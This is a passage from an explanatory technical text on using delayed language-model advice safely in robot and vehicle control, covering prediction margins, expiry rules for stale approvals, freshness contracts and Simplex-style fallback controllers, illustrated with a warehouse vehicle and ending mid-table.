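When advice arrives late, the delay is in the measurement instead of the command, but the calculation is much the same. The first step is easier for the warehouse vehicle because it can measure how far it has moved since the camera took the image. The second step is the same, except that τ is now the age of the advice.

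Molnar and colleagues simulated car following with a delay of 1 second. The original controller, which didn't account for the delay, violated the safety limit even while the car ahead kept a constant speed. A controller that predicted the motion of both cars kept the follower safe until the car ahead braked, because it had assumed that car would keep a constant speed. Adding a margin for braking of up to 2.5 m/s² kept the follower safe throughout, since the car ahead braked at 2 m/s². This margin adds about 2.1 m to the gap.

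The paper's second example is a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that balances upright, driving towards an obstacle that it must duck under. The obstacle is at head height and moving towards the Segway. Without delay, the Segway leans back and passes underneath. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and the same controller, it hits the obstacle, and the controller sends much larger commands to the motors. When the controller allows for the delay, the Segway first backs away to make room and then leans forward to pass underneath. This works even though the controller's prediction understates the obstacle's speed by 0.05 m/s.

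The Segway needs very little margin. The designers allowed for a speed error of 0.055 m/s, which amounts to 5.5 mm over 0.1 seconds. Over 5 seconds, it would amount to 27.5 cm, more than the obstacle's 20 cm radius.

### Limited brakes

A barrier condition can also require more braking than the machine can produce. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses delay and actuator limits together. In its simulation, a car driving at 20 m/s approaches another driving at 14 m/s from 105 m behind. The rear car can brake at no more than 1.96 m/s², and its commands take effect 1.2 seconds late.

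Kiss and colleagues' controller has to satisfy one condition on distance and another on the size of the command. The two can conflict, for example when staying clear requires 4 m/s² of braking and the command limit is lower. They derive a test for whether a command that satisfies both always exists. To make that more likely, they include the braking distance in the barrier function, so the car starts to brake while gentle braking is still enough. Removing a speed difference of 6 m/s at 1.96 m/s² uses 9.2 m of the gap, and the delay uses another 7.2 m.

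A controller that did not account for the delay violated both conditions because it braked too late and then commanded more braking than the limit allowed. With prediction, the controller sent each command 1.2 seconds before it took effect, and the car braked exactly as it would have without a delay. Kiss and colleagues then set the controller's assumed delay to 0.6 seconds, half the real one. The car came too close, but adding an extra margin allowed it to meet both conditions.

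These tests cover errors in the assumed delay but not unexpected behavior by other traffic, because the car ahead kept a constant speed. A larger margin requires earlier or harder braking, so adding it may make two otherwise compatible conditions conflict. This becomes the main difficulty at long delays, where the margin has to be large.

### How the margin grows

The position error aτ²/2 grows with the square of the delay τ. The table shows this error for a road user, such as a car, that can speed up or slow down at up to 3 m/s², and for a pedestrian who starts from a standstill. The pedestrian figures assume a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s, the default limits in Koschi, Pek and colleagues' *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*.

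| Delay | Road user who may change speed by 3 m/s² | Pedestrian starting from a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 0.5 s | 37.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 s | 6 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 s | 37.5 m | 6.7 m |

A delay 50 times as long makes the car's uncertainty 2,500 times as large, or less if the road user stops before the delay ends. A forklift driving at 2 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops within 0.7 m, while a constant-speed prediction puts it 10 m from its starting point after 5 seconds. The error is then 9.3 m, instead of the 37.5 m calculated without accounting for the stop. The pedestrian's top speed also limits the uncertainty, which grows by a steady 2 m per second after 3.3 seconds.

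Errors in the measured speed add to these figures. In the recordings that Koschi, Pek and colleagues used, the uncertainty in a pedestrian's speed ranged from 0.21 to 1.5 m/s. Even 0.21 m/s adds about a metre over 5 seconds.

In that test, the regions predicted for 11 walking pedestrians 2 seconds ahead contained every recorded position. Predictions of up to 5 seconds also had no failures. But the researchers set the speed limit for pedestrians at 2 m/s because people start to run at about that speed, so anyone who runs exceeds it. The software then raises the limit for that person, which helps only if it receives a new measurement in time.

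### When the margin leaves no useful action

No vehicle can prevent a worker from walking into it, so it is reasonable to require that the vehicle be at rest if contact occurs. Koschi and Althoff call this passive safety. Suppose the camera image shows a worker standing in the aisle. The warehouse vehicle takes 6 seconds from then to receive advice and brake to a stop. In that time it travels 11 m and the worker could walk 8.7 m towards it. Adding a body radius of 0.35 m brings the total to about 20 m. Advice can therefore guarantee a stop before contact only if the worker was at least 20 m away in the image. For a stop based on a fresh laser scan, the same calculation gives 1.9 m.

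Driving more slowly helped GPT-6 Astra in the empty car park, but it helps less here. Halving the vehicle's speed to 1 m/s reduces its share of the 20 m from 11 m to 5.3 m, but reduces the worker's share only from 9 m to 8 m, because the worker has almost as much time to walk.

A vehicle that kept these distances could rarely use an aisle with people in it. The same problem occurs in traffic at much shorter distances. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated cars approaching a zebra crossing while a pedestrian crosses. Conventional methods predict such a large region for the pedestrian that neither car can proceed. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes experiments with a small model racing car, in which the predicted region grew exponentially with uncertainty about the car's own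 parameters, so a backup safety controller took over more often. Predicting less far ahead reduces the problem, but a prediction based on old advice has to cover at least the age of that advice.

The calculation also covers only people the camera saw. Koschi and Althoff account for hidden road users by assuming someone may be standing just outside the field of view and computing a region for that imaginary person too. If the image is 5 seconds old, someone could have come out of any side aisle since it was taken, so the vehicle would have to slow down for every aisle.

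Late advice can still be usable when it concerns things that hardly move. A rack stays where it is, and the edge of a puddle advancing at 1 cm per second moves only 5 cm in 5 seconds. Bounding that movement can therefore keep a warning about a spill usable for several seconds. Some facts have no such bound, such as whether an aisle is open, because a supervisor can close it at any moment with a spoken order.

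For anything that moves by itself, robust prediction is mainly a tool for the fast loop, which starts from a new measurement each time and so needs quick calculations. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, save time by computing only how far another vehicle could move towards the robot. In their tests on a simulated small vehicle, predicting 1.65 seconds ahead took 0.154 seconds this way, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full region. The faster method gave distances up to 4.8% shorter than the full calculation, so a designer who wants a guarantee should add that much back. Even 0.154 seconds is about three control periods for the warehouse vehicle, which would need a simpler bound such as aτ²/2.

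### Worst-case bounds and probabilistic forecasts

These bounds may be too cautious, because workers almost never turn and walk towards a vehicle. One way to loosen them is to exclude behaviour that is possible but unreasonable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) introduces driving rules that do this. They ignore the possibility that a comet hits the car ahead and stops it instantly, but they allow for emergency braking.

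The gap between two vehicles must still cover the full delay. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the gap has to be large enough to prevent a collision even if the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Even if the rear vehicle never accelerates, two warehouse vehicles driving at 2 m/s with equal brakes need a gap of 0.2 m for a response time of 0.1 seconds and 10 m for 5 seconds.

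Assuming that people follow traffic rules can shrink the predicted regions further. Koschi, Pek and colleagues assume at first that pedestrians keep off the road except at crossings. If someone steps into the road, the software drops that assumption and predicts that the person will cross by the shortest route, within a corridor 2 m wide. According to CommonRoad's page on *SPOT*, a prediction tool that works this way, dropping an assumption enlarges the predicted region and leaves the automated car less room to drive.

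Koschi and Althoff tested their method with a real car and report that such predictions do not make the car overly cautious. Their software can recompute the regions 50 times a second, so each region starts from a recent measurement. This is good evidence against the objection when the fast loop computes the bounds, but it doesn't help with advice that is 5 seconds old.

A probabilistic forecast can use what people usually do and estimate the chance of a collision, which a worst-case region can't. However, Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that it can't prove a manoeuvre is collision-free. Both methods require people's positions and how fast they can move, but a forecast also depends on estimates of what they are likely to do, and it can assign a high probability to the wrong behaviour.

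*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which a robot collided with a person because its forecast gave too little probability to the person's path. The robot's model assumed that the person was walking to one of two places, but the person walked straight between them. Avoiding the full worst-case region would have prevented the collision, but the robot would have taken a less efficient route.

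They propose a compromise in which the software rules out movements to which the model assigns a very low probability and treats all the others as equally possible. The robot then passed safely despite the same wrong assumption about the person's destination, in simulation and in a test with a real robot. The compromise still fails if the person does something the software has ruled out.

Learning a person's habits on the spot also takes time. In one of their examples, the robot starts 90% sure a person is moving at random. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds of observation to become 90% sure the person is walking straight ahead.

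Conformal prediction is a more careful way to use past behaviour. The designer records many encounters, measures how wrong the forecasts were, and draws a region around each new forecast large enough to have covered, say, 90% of those encounters. The designer doesn't need to know people's goals, but future encounters have to resemble the recorded ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) shows that using the regions can break this condition, because when a vehicle keeps a larger distance, others respond to it differently than they did in the recordings.

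In their simulations with three vehicles, the regions should have missed at most 10% of positions but missed 40.4%. With two vehicles, the regions were too large. They missed 0.3% of positions, well below the 15% limit, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck. Repeatedly collecting new encounters, retraining the forecaster and recalculating the regions brought the miss rate to 7.1% with three vehicles and 4.1% with two, both within the limits. All the simulated vehicles used similar planning software, so people might be harder to adapt to. For example, workers who learn that a vehicle always stops for them may start to walk in front of it.

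In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff recommend probabilistic models for long-term planning and worst-case sets for checking that a manoeuvre is safe. This division suits the warehouse vehicle. The language model can recommend another aisle because workers usually gather near the packing station, and if that forecast is wrong, the vehicle loses some time. Before each movement, the fast loop can check the movement against a worst-case bound that starts from the latest scan, when the uncertainty is still only centimetres.

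## Deciding when advice has expired

A worst-case bound that starts from the latest scan covers the next fraction of a second. The warehouse vehicle also has to decide how long to rely on the language model's approval, such as "the aisle is clear, keep going", when it was based on an image that is now 5 seconds old.

### The gap between approval and use

A correct answer can cause an accident if it takes effect too late. Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car driving at 25 m/s towards a rock 100 m away. The car's computer measures the distance correctly and correctly calculates that braking at 3.125 m/s² will stop the car just short of the rock. But the calculation takes 1 second, so the car is only 75 m from the rock when it starts to brake. If it brakes at the calculated rate, it hits the rock at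 about 45 km/h.

Kopetz and Steiner compensate for the delay by calculating the braking needed at the moment the brakes will respond. By then the car will be 75 m from the rock and will need to brake at 4.167 m/s². This works because the rock stays where it is and the engineer knows the delay in advance. In a busy aisle, obstacles move, and a language model's delay isn't known in advance.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, study the same gap in systems where a language model approves or rejects each action before the software carries it out. They compare it to a security flaw known as "time of check to time of use", in which an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. A delayed approval can go wrong without an attacker, because the plant changes by itself between the check and the action. A more accurate model wouldn't help.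 If the model correctly judges that the aisle is clear and a forklift pulls in 2 seconds later, the approval is wrong by the time the vehicle acts on it.

### A fixed age limit

The simplest expiry rule rejects any advice older than a set limit. ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, an open-source controller for wheeled robots, treats velocity commands as stale after 0.5 seconds by default and then stops the robot. Commands in DrivingBench also expired, but the model chose how long each one lasted.

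An age limit on commands is reliable only if the timestamp reflects when the sensor data was captured. An earlier release of ros2_control has a setting that calculates a command's age from the timestamp in the message. If a program turns the language model's answer into a velocity command and stamps it with the current time, the controller treats the command as new, even if the image the model used is 5 seconds old.

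If a quantity has a known maximum rate of change, engineers can calculate the age limit for a reading. In the lecture slides *Real-Time Entities and Images*, Lee (2010) divides the error the designer can tolerate by that maximum rate. The temperature of engine oil changes by at most 10% a minute, so a reading stays accurate to within 1% for 6 seconds. An accelerator pedal can move through its whole range in a second, so its reading stays that accurate for only 10 milliseconds. A single limit for both would be far too long for the pedal or needlessly short for the oil.

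Some advice lasts much longer than the rest, but age can't reflect this difference. As *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) points out, the age of information doesn't depend on how the information is used.

The limit also has to be long enough for the answer to arrive. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, describe a four-legged robot with a camera that shares what it sees with a small car that has none. A server runs a vision-language model and a language model, and fixed software checks each proposed movement before sending it. Every command has a period of validity, which must satisfy

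T_valid ≥ T_total + δ_margin,

where T_total is the delay of the whole chain and δ_margin is a reserve. If a command fails this freshness check or any earlier one, the robots hold their position or stop.

This condition prevents commands from expiring before they arrive, but it makes the minimum limit depend on how fast the computers are, while safety depends on how fast the surroundings change. A slower model would require a longer limit in the same aisle. The warehouse vehicle would reject every answer from its model under ros2_control's default limit of 0.5 seconds, but a limit of 10 seconds would make it accept all of them, including "the aisle is clear" when someone has since walked in.

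### How often approvals go out of date

Shraga and colleagues measured the problem in five simulated systems, none of which is a robot. DeltaIoT adjusts the radio links in a network of sensors, SimTune tunes a simulator of cloud computing, and mRUBiS repairs an online marketplace. Switch chooses among object-detection models as the load changes, and SimDex assigns jobs to servers.

In each system, a controller proposes actions and a fixed program, the reference checker, labels each one acceptable or not by comparing a number with a threshold. In DeltaIoT, for example, packet loss must not exceed 10%. The researchers reran the checker on each proposed action using the state recorded several steps later. The action stayed the same, so any change in its label came from the change in state. This method doesn't show what would have happened if the system had waited, because delaying the action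 would have changed the later states.

They report three rates, each with a different denominator.

| Rate | Actions included | What counts | Result after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All proposed actions | Any change of verdict, in either direction | 5.3–48.4% across the five systems |
| Approval expiry | Actions that passed and were acceptable when checked | No longer acceptable when used | 3.4–24.7% without an expiry rule |
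| Use-time invalidity | Actions that a language model approved | Not acceptable when used, for whatever reason | 11.5–36.8% across four models, in DeltaIoT |

Approval expiry is the best measure of the danger from delay. The rate of verdict change also includes rejected actions that later became acceptable, which are missed opportunities but don't cause harm. Use-time invalidity includes approvals that were wrong from the start. That figure comes from four small or inexpensive models, including Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini. A stronger model would probably make fewer of those initial mistakes, but its approvals could still expire.

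In mRUBiS, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster model would help. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, the share was already about 48% after one step and hardly rose or fell after that, so reducing the delay from eight steps to two would achieve almost nothing. Half of the verdicts would change if each were a coin toss, so an approval in these two systems gives little information about whether the action will still be acceptable one step later.

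These percentages don't transfer to the warehouse vehicle because the length of a step differs between the systems. The longest delay tested was ten steps, while the vehicle's 5 seconds equal 100 of its control periods.

### The Freshness-Bounded Shield

To catch expired approvals, Shraga and colleagues propose a rule that they call the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It calculates a validity horizon, which is the estimated time for which a piece of advice stays usable. Let z be the measured number, m its distance from the threshold on the safe side, and v a running average of how much z has recently changed per step. The horizon in steps is

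δ = min(δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(v, ε)),

and the software updates the average at each step with

v = 0.1 · |z_now − z_previous| + 0.9 · v_previous.

The horizon δ is roughly m/v, the margin divided by the recent speed of change, up to a maximum of δ_max. A small number ε keeps the horizon finite when nothing moves. The software carries out an approved action only if the margin was positive at the observation and the number of steps since then doesn't exceed δ, rounded down. This rule doesn't need a plant model.

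Suppose that "keep going" is acceptable for the warehouse vehicle only while the gap ahead is more than 3 m. When the camera takes the image, the scanner measures a gap of 9 m, which is closing by 0.1 m per scan. The margin is 6 m, so the horizon is 6/0.1 = 60 steps, or 3 seconds. Advice that is 5 seconds old has expired, which is the right result because the vehicle covers 10 m in that time and the gap was only 9 m.

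Now suppose someone steps out just before the camera takes the image, and the gap drops from 9 m to 4 m between two scans. The margin is 1 m, and v rises to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.59 m per step. The horizon is 1/0.59, or about 1.7 steps, which is less than a tenth of a second and too short for any answer from the language model to arrive in time.

The researchers also tested versions that used only the margin or only the recent change. The table shows the percentage of approvals that had expired after eight steps.

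| Rule | DeltaIoT | SimTune | mRUBiS | Switch | SimDex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry rule | 24.0 | 24.7 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Recent change only | 23.9 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Margin only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shield (both) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The shield reduced the rate of expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%, and the margin alone reduced it further. But a rule can achieve a low rate by rejecting almost everything, so the rules also have to be judged by how well the system works under them. Shraga and colleagues made that comparison only in DeltaIoT, where the shield removed the expired approvals without lowering the average reward, which was −960 both with the shield and with no expiry rule. The reward fell to −1050 with the margin-only rule and to −1200 with a fixed deadline.

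The comparison with the fixed deadline probably favours the shield too much. Every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept or reject them all, and judging by the low reward, it probably rejected them all. The test therefore compares the shield with using the fallback every time. In a system whose delays vary, a sensible age limit would accept the quicker answers and might lose much less reward.

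The experiments also did not include an end-to-end test with a language model. The approvals came from the reference checker, so they were always right when issued. This isolates the effect of time, but a real judge also makes mistakes, which the shield doesn't detect. The shield also needs a number with a threshold, such as the gap ahead, because it divides the margin between them. It can't do this for an instruction like "do not enter, chemical spill."

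### When a sudden change beats the estimate

Shraga and colleagues describe the shield as a heuristic because the reading can change faster in the future than it has recently. If the reading could never change by more than b per step, an approval would be safe for m/b steps, as in Lee's calculation. The shield uses the running average v instead of b, so it can't guarantee that an approval is safe for the number of steps it calculates.

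Suppose a faster model answers the warehouse vehicle in 2 seconds. The gap was 9 m in the image, so the horizon is again 60 steps. One second after the image, a worker steps out from behind a rack 2.5 m ahead of the vehicle. The approval is 40 steps old when it arrives, which is within the horizon, so it is accepted even though the gap has been below 3 m for a full second.

The average can also react too slowly to an object in plain view. Suppose the vehicle has been standing still for a while, so v is practically zero, and a forklift 9 m away starts to approach at 2 m/s. Seven scans later, the camera takes an image. The gap is now 8.3 m and the margin 5.3 m, but v has risen only to about 0.052 m per step, roughly half the true speed. The horizon is therefore 101 steps, so an approval to drive off would still pass when it is 100 steps old. At the forklift's true speed, the gap falls below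 3 m after 53 steps, and the forklift reaches the vehicle after 83.

Using the highest possible closing speed for b would prevent the second error. If neither vehicle exceeds 2 m/s, the gap can shrink by at most 0.2 m per step, and the horizon is 26 steps. This bound would not prevent the first error, because the reading jumps when someone appears from behind a rack, and the vehicle can detect that only with a new measurement.

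### A deadline for the current plan

A more detailed calculation can also account for where people are and how the robot brakes. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, considers a robot that keeps following its current plan while a language model interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request. The software predicts the robot's path if it follows the plan for a given time and then brakes, testing times from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. It adds margins for errors in the robot's motion and in the predicted paths of pedestrians. The longest time that keeps the robot clear of walls and people becomes the deadline, and the robot brakes then whether or not the model has answered.

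The calculation doesn't need a limit on the model's response time, because the deadline applies to the old plan. A late answer can still be useful because some of its information, such as "this corridor is closed", stays true for longer than the rest. The software adds that information to the map, plans a new route and checks the route against current predictions of where people will be.

In these tests, waiting for the model (Qwen3-4B) to finish reasoning reduced the share of wrong decisions about signs to 1%, from 25% when it answered immediately. Continuing until the deadline also reduced late arrivals by up to 64% compared with stopping as soon as the model started to think.

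In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anyone while moving, but pedestrians walked into it while it was stationary in 32% of them. Real people would presumably do this less often, since the simulated pedestrians never gave way. The robot also knew every pedestrian's position and speed, so the tests don't cover a worker hidden behind a rack. The margins are statistical because they come from conformal prediction. Iqbal also ran the model on a small onboard computer while it controlled a simulated robot in real time, with thinking times of about 26 to 92 seconds.

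### Conditions that the software checks at every step

Classical control has a similar choice between watching for a change and calculating an expiry time. *Event-triggered and self-triggered stabilization of distributed networked control systems* (2011) describes both methods. An event-triggered system monitors a condition and sends a new measurement when that condition triggers one. A self-triggered system uses a plant model and the last measurement to calculate in advance how long it can safely wait.

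Calculating ahead saves communication and computing, but the warehouse vehicle scans its surroundings 20 times a second anyway. It can attach the condition "the gap ahead is more than 3 m" to the approval and check that condition on every scan. In the example of the worker behind the rack, the first scan that shows the worker would then cancel the approval.

Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, build a driving system around such conditions. Their software generates a short list of possible futures for a car on a simulated highway, such as staying in lane while the car ahead brakes hard. A language model picks one, and the software stores the choice as a forecast in a fixed format. Besides the chosen action, the forecast contains:

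- a horizon, which is the number of steps for which it may be used;
- validity conditions, which must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 m to the car in front;
- abort conditions, which cancel the forecast as soon as one becomes true, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds;
- a fallback action.

The conditions may refer only to the gap in front, the time to collision and a "drift score" that measures how far the scene has departed from the forecast. If the software can't read a condition, it discards the forecast. At each step, it also cancels the forecast if the horizon has passed, a validity condition fails, an abort condition holds or the drift score is too high. It then uses a fallback action and requests a new forecast.

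The format lets a fixed program check the model's advice without interpreting sentences, but it can express only what those three numbers measure. A condition such as "nobody has closed the aisle" would fail to parse.

### Whether the delay really disappeared

Qiu and Schotten's main result concerns what they call effective lag,

L_eff = L_sel + L_dec − H,

where L_sel is the average time the model takes to select a forecast, L_dec is the average time for each decision while the forecast is in use, and H is the horizon. With GPT-5.4 mini, the lag fell from +3.07 seconds at a horizon of 1 second to −0.01 seconds at 4 seconds. Adding H back to each result gives the time that the model calls took.

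| Horizon H | Effective lag | Time for the model calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about 4 seconds throughout, so the lag fell only because the formula subtracts a larger H. An effective lag of zero means each forecast lasts as long as the next one takes to produce. Even then, on a real road, a forecast that takes 4 seconds to produce and stays in use for another 4 would rely on measurements almost 8 seconds old by the end. If the 4-second horizon started at the measurement instead, the forecast would expire just as it arrived.

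The system counts the horizon from the step at which it issues the forecast. In a simulator that waits for the model, counting from the measurement would give the same result, because no simulated time passes between the two. According to Farama Foundation's *Intersection*, part of the documentation for the simulator family that Qiu and Schotten used, the software supplies an action, and all the vehicles then move until the next decision is due.

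The DeepSeek-v4-flash results strongly suggest that the simulator waited for the model. The effective lag was 51.16 seconds at a horizon of 3 seconds, so the model calls took about 54 seconds. Each run lasted only 20 simulated seconds, yet the car averaged 80 km/h without a collision in any of its ten runs. On a real road, it would have travelled 1.2 km before the first decision was ready. The experiments therefore tested the model's choices and the forecast format, but not whether the system tolerates delay.

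The absence of collisions is weak evidence for other reasons too. Each setting had ten runs, and every setting used the same ten starting situations. Qiu and Schotten calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. None of the 20 settings in their sweeps produced a collision. The language models that drove directly without a forecast had no collisions either, and the researchers don't claim their system is safer. They credit the validity and abort conditions with preventing collisions, but no sweep removed those conditions to test this.

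The main version of the system also makes a second language model call at every step to decide what to do with the stored forecast, so a loop that waits for this call can't be fast. Another version applies only the fixed checks, which is closer to what the warehouse vehicle needs. It cut GPT-5.4 mini's call time from 3.40 to 1.78 seconds and had no collisions with three of the five models. With Qwen3-235B, it crashed in one of ten runs, and with the small Llama-3.2-3B, it completed none. Qiu and Schotten treat this version as a diagnostic test, not as a controller for real use.

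Results are very different when the simulation keeps running. In *SWIFT* (2026), a simulated car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering commands until new ones took effect. Its driving score was 75.62 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.24 with 500 ms and 11.32 with 1 second. In *DriveWLA* (2026), a driving model with an average delay of 1.73 seconds had its score fall from 41.47 in a simulator that paused to 29.40 in one that kept running. But the part of the score for avoiding collisions rose, perhaps because the car completed less of its route. Neither experiment used expiry conditions, so the results don't show how well they would work.

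### What each message must carry

Shraga and colleagues propose a "freshness contract", under which every approval records the situation and action that the model checked, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback. For the warehouse vehicle, an approval could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Approved action | Continue along aisle 4 at up to 2 m/s |
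| Measurement time | 14:00:00 |
| Conditions | The gap ahead is more than 3 m; the vehicle is still on the stretch of floor that the image showed |
| Expiry | 14:00:08 |
| Fallback | Brake to a stop |

The measurement time must be that of the oldest observation the approval depends on. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, analyses surveillance systems that raise an alarm only when several sensors agree, and shows that such a decision is as old as its oldest required source. If the model's answer depends on both a camera image from 5 seconds ago and a list of closed aisles from 30 seconds ago, the answer is 30 seconds old, even if the list has only just arrived.

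Requiring more sources therefore makes a decision older. For n sensors that report independently at intervals of P, each with a delay of d, Monzon Baeza derives an average age of

d + P · k/(n + 1)

when the decision needs k of them. With three cameras that each send an image every 4 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, a decision that needs any one image is 6 seconds old on average, and one that needs all three is 8 seconds old. The extra cameras may still be worth having, because agreement among them reduces false alarms.

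The vehicle's software should attach the camera's timestamp to the advice, since the language model may copy it wrongly. All the computers involved also need synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock is a second ahead of the vehicle's, every image appears a second newer than it is.

The fast loop must be able to test every condition with its own sensors. The designer should set a minimum list of conditions for every approval, such as the 3 m gap, and let the model add conditions but not remove any from the list. Without this list, an approval that left out a condition by mistake would be easier to satisfy than a complete one. The condition about the stretch of floor is necessary because an image can't justify approving floor that it didn't show.

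An approval needs an expiry time even when all its conditions still hold, because the scanner would miss some changes, such as solvent leaking onto the floor just after the image was taken. The expiry time limits how long the vehicle relies on the model for such hazards. The designer has to choose it by judging how quickly these hazards can arise, since there is no margin to calculate it from.

The expiry time also determines whether the vehicle can keep moving. According to Lee's slides, a measurement can be used at any moment without checking its age only if it stays accurate for longer than the interval between updates plus all the delays. For the warehouse vehicle, that total is 10 seconds with one request at a time and 6 seconds with a new image every second. The example's 8-second expiry is therefore long enough only if requests overlap and no answer is unusually slow. With one request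 at a time, the vehicle would have a valid approval for 3 seconds out of every 5 and would brake in between.

Only advice that permits an action should expire with time. If "do not enter, chemical spill" lapsed after 8 seconds, the vehicle would drive into the spill. A prohibition should therefore stay in force until a newer observation or a person lifts it, even though this will cause some unnecessary detours.

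A fallback stored in the message needs the same care because it is as old as the rest of the message. "Move to the left side of the aisle" may have been safe when the camera took the image, but someone could be standing there now. Shraga and colleagues point out that continuing with the last command isn't automatically safe either. So the message should name a fallback that engineers have checked in advance, and the fast loop should carry it out using current measurements.

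## Switching to a verified fallback controller

A fallback such as "brake to a stop" protects the warehouse vehicle only if the braking starts early enough. If the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s half a metre from a wall, it will hit the wall whatever its software does. The fast loop therefore needs a rule for taking control from the main controller while the fallback can still succeed.

The Simplex architecture provides such a rule and has three parts. The main controller does the useful work, and nobody has to prove it safe. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. A decision module, which they also verify, checks in every control period whether the main controller may stay in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student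 may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which monitors a machine while it operates and alters commands that would make it unsafe. Simplex replaces such a command completely, whereas a barrier function usually adjusts it slightly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) allows the main controller to be a human pilot, a neural network or complex software of another kind. The warehouse vehicle's main controller is the language model together with the software that turns its advice into movements.

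Engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller, which is useful with language models because providers often replace them. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. A poor one would keep triggering the fallback, and the vehicle would get little done.

### The recoverable set

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it violates no safety condition, and recoverable if the fallback controller could take over from there and keep every later state admissible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

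For a vehicle facing a fixed wall, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, r the time before the brakes respond and b the braking rate. The state is recoverable if

d ≥ v·r + v²/(2b).

For the warehouse vehicle at 2 m/s, this is the familiar 1.2 m.

The decision module can't wait until the distance is exactly 1.2 m, because it checks only once per control period and the vehicle moves 0.1 m between checks. It has to make sure that the vehicle will still be recoverable at the next check. With a control period of T, the main controller may continue only if

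d ≥ v·(T + r) + v²/(2b),

which is 1.3 m for the warehouse vehicle.

Suppose a scan shows the wall 1.35 m away. The main controller is allowed to continue, and the next scan shows 1.25 m. This is below the 1.3 m threshold, so the fallback brakes and the vehicle stops 5 cm from the wall. If the threshold were 1.2 m, the vehicle would continue at 1.25 m and the next scan would show 1.15 m. The fallback would then brake too late, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

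This calculation assumes that the vehicle can't go faster than 2 m/s. At lower speeds, the main controller might accelerate the vehicle just before the fallback takes over. If the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s², the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.49 m.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, handles this by considering every command the main controller could send. Its decision module also looks two periods ahead instead of one, because the fallback runs on its own schedule and may need up to a period to act. In the warehouse vehicle, the extra period would raise the threshold from 1.3 to 1.4 m.

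### Why the switch can't use the language model's view

Now suppose the decision module takes its distance from the camera image that the language model has just analysed. That image is 5 seconds old and the vehicle has driven 10 m since, so the threshold would have to be 11.3 m. With a threshold of 1.3 m, the module would never brake in time, because the old image would still show 10 m of free floor at the moment of collision.

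Correcting for the vehicle's own motion removes the extra 10 m for a wall, but no threshold can account for a pallet that fell into the aisle after the camera took the image.

The switch must never depend on the slow language model's output. The decision module needs the latest scan and must keep running when the model is slow or doesn't answer. The model's advice may still trigger the fallback early, for example because of a spill that the scanner can't detect. An expired approval may also trigger it early, but an approval must never postpone the switch.

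### What the guarantee assumes

The safety argument works one control period at a time. Suppose the vehicle is in a recoverable state. The main controller may continue if the vehicle will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever that controller does until then. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still keep the vehicle safe. In both cases the vehicle is safe until the next check, where the same reasoning applies.

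Desai and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller except the range of commands it can send, so it covers a language model as well as any other program. It does require assumptions about everything else, which the table shows for the warehouse vehicle.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
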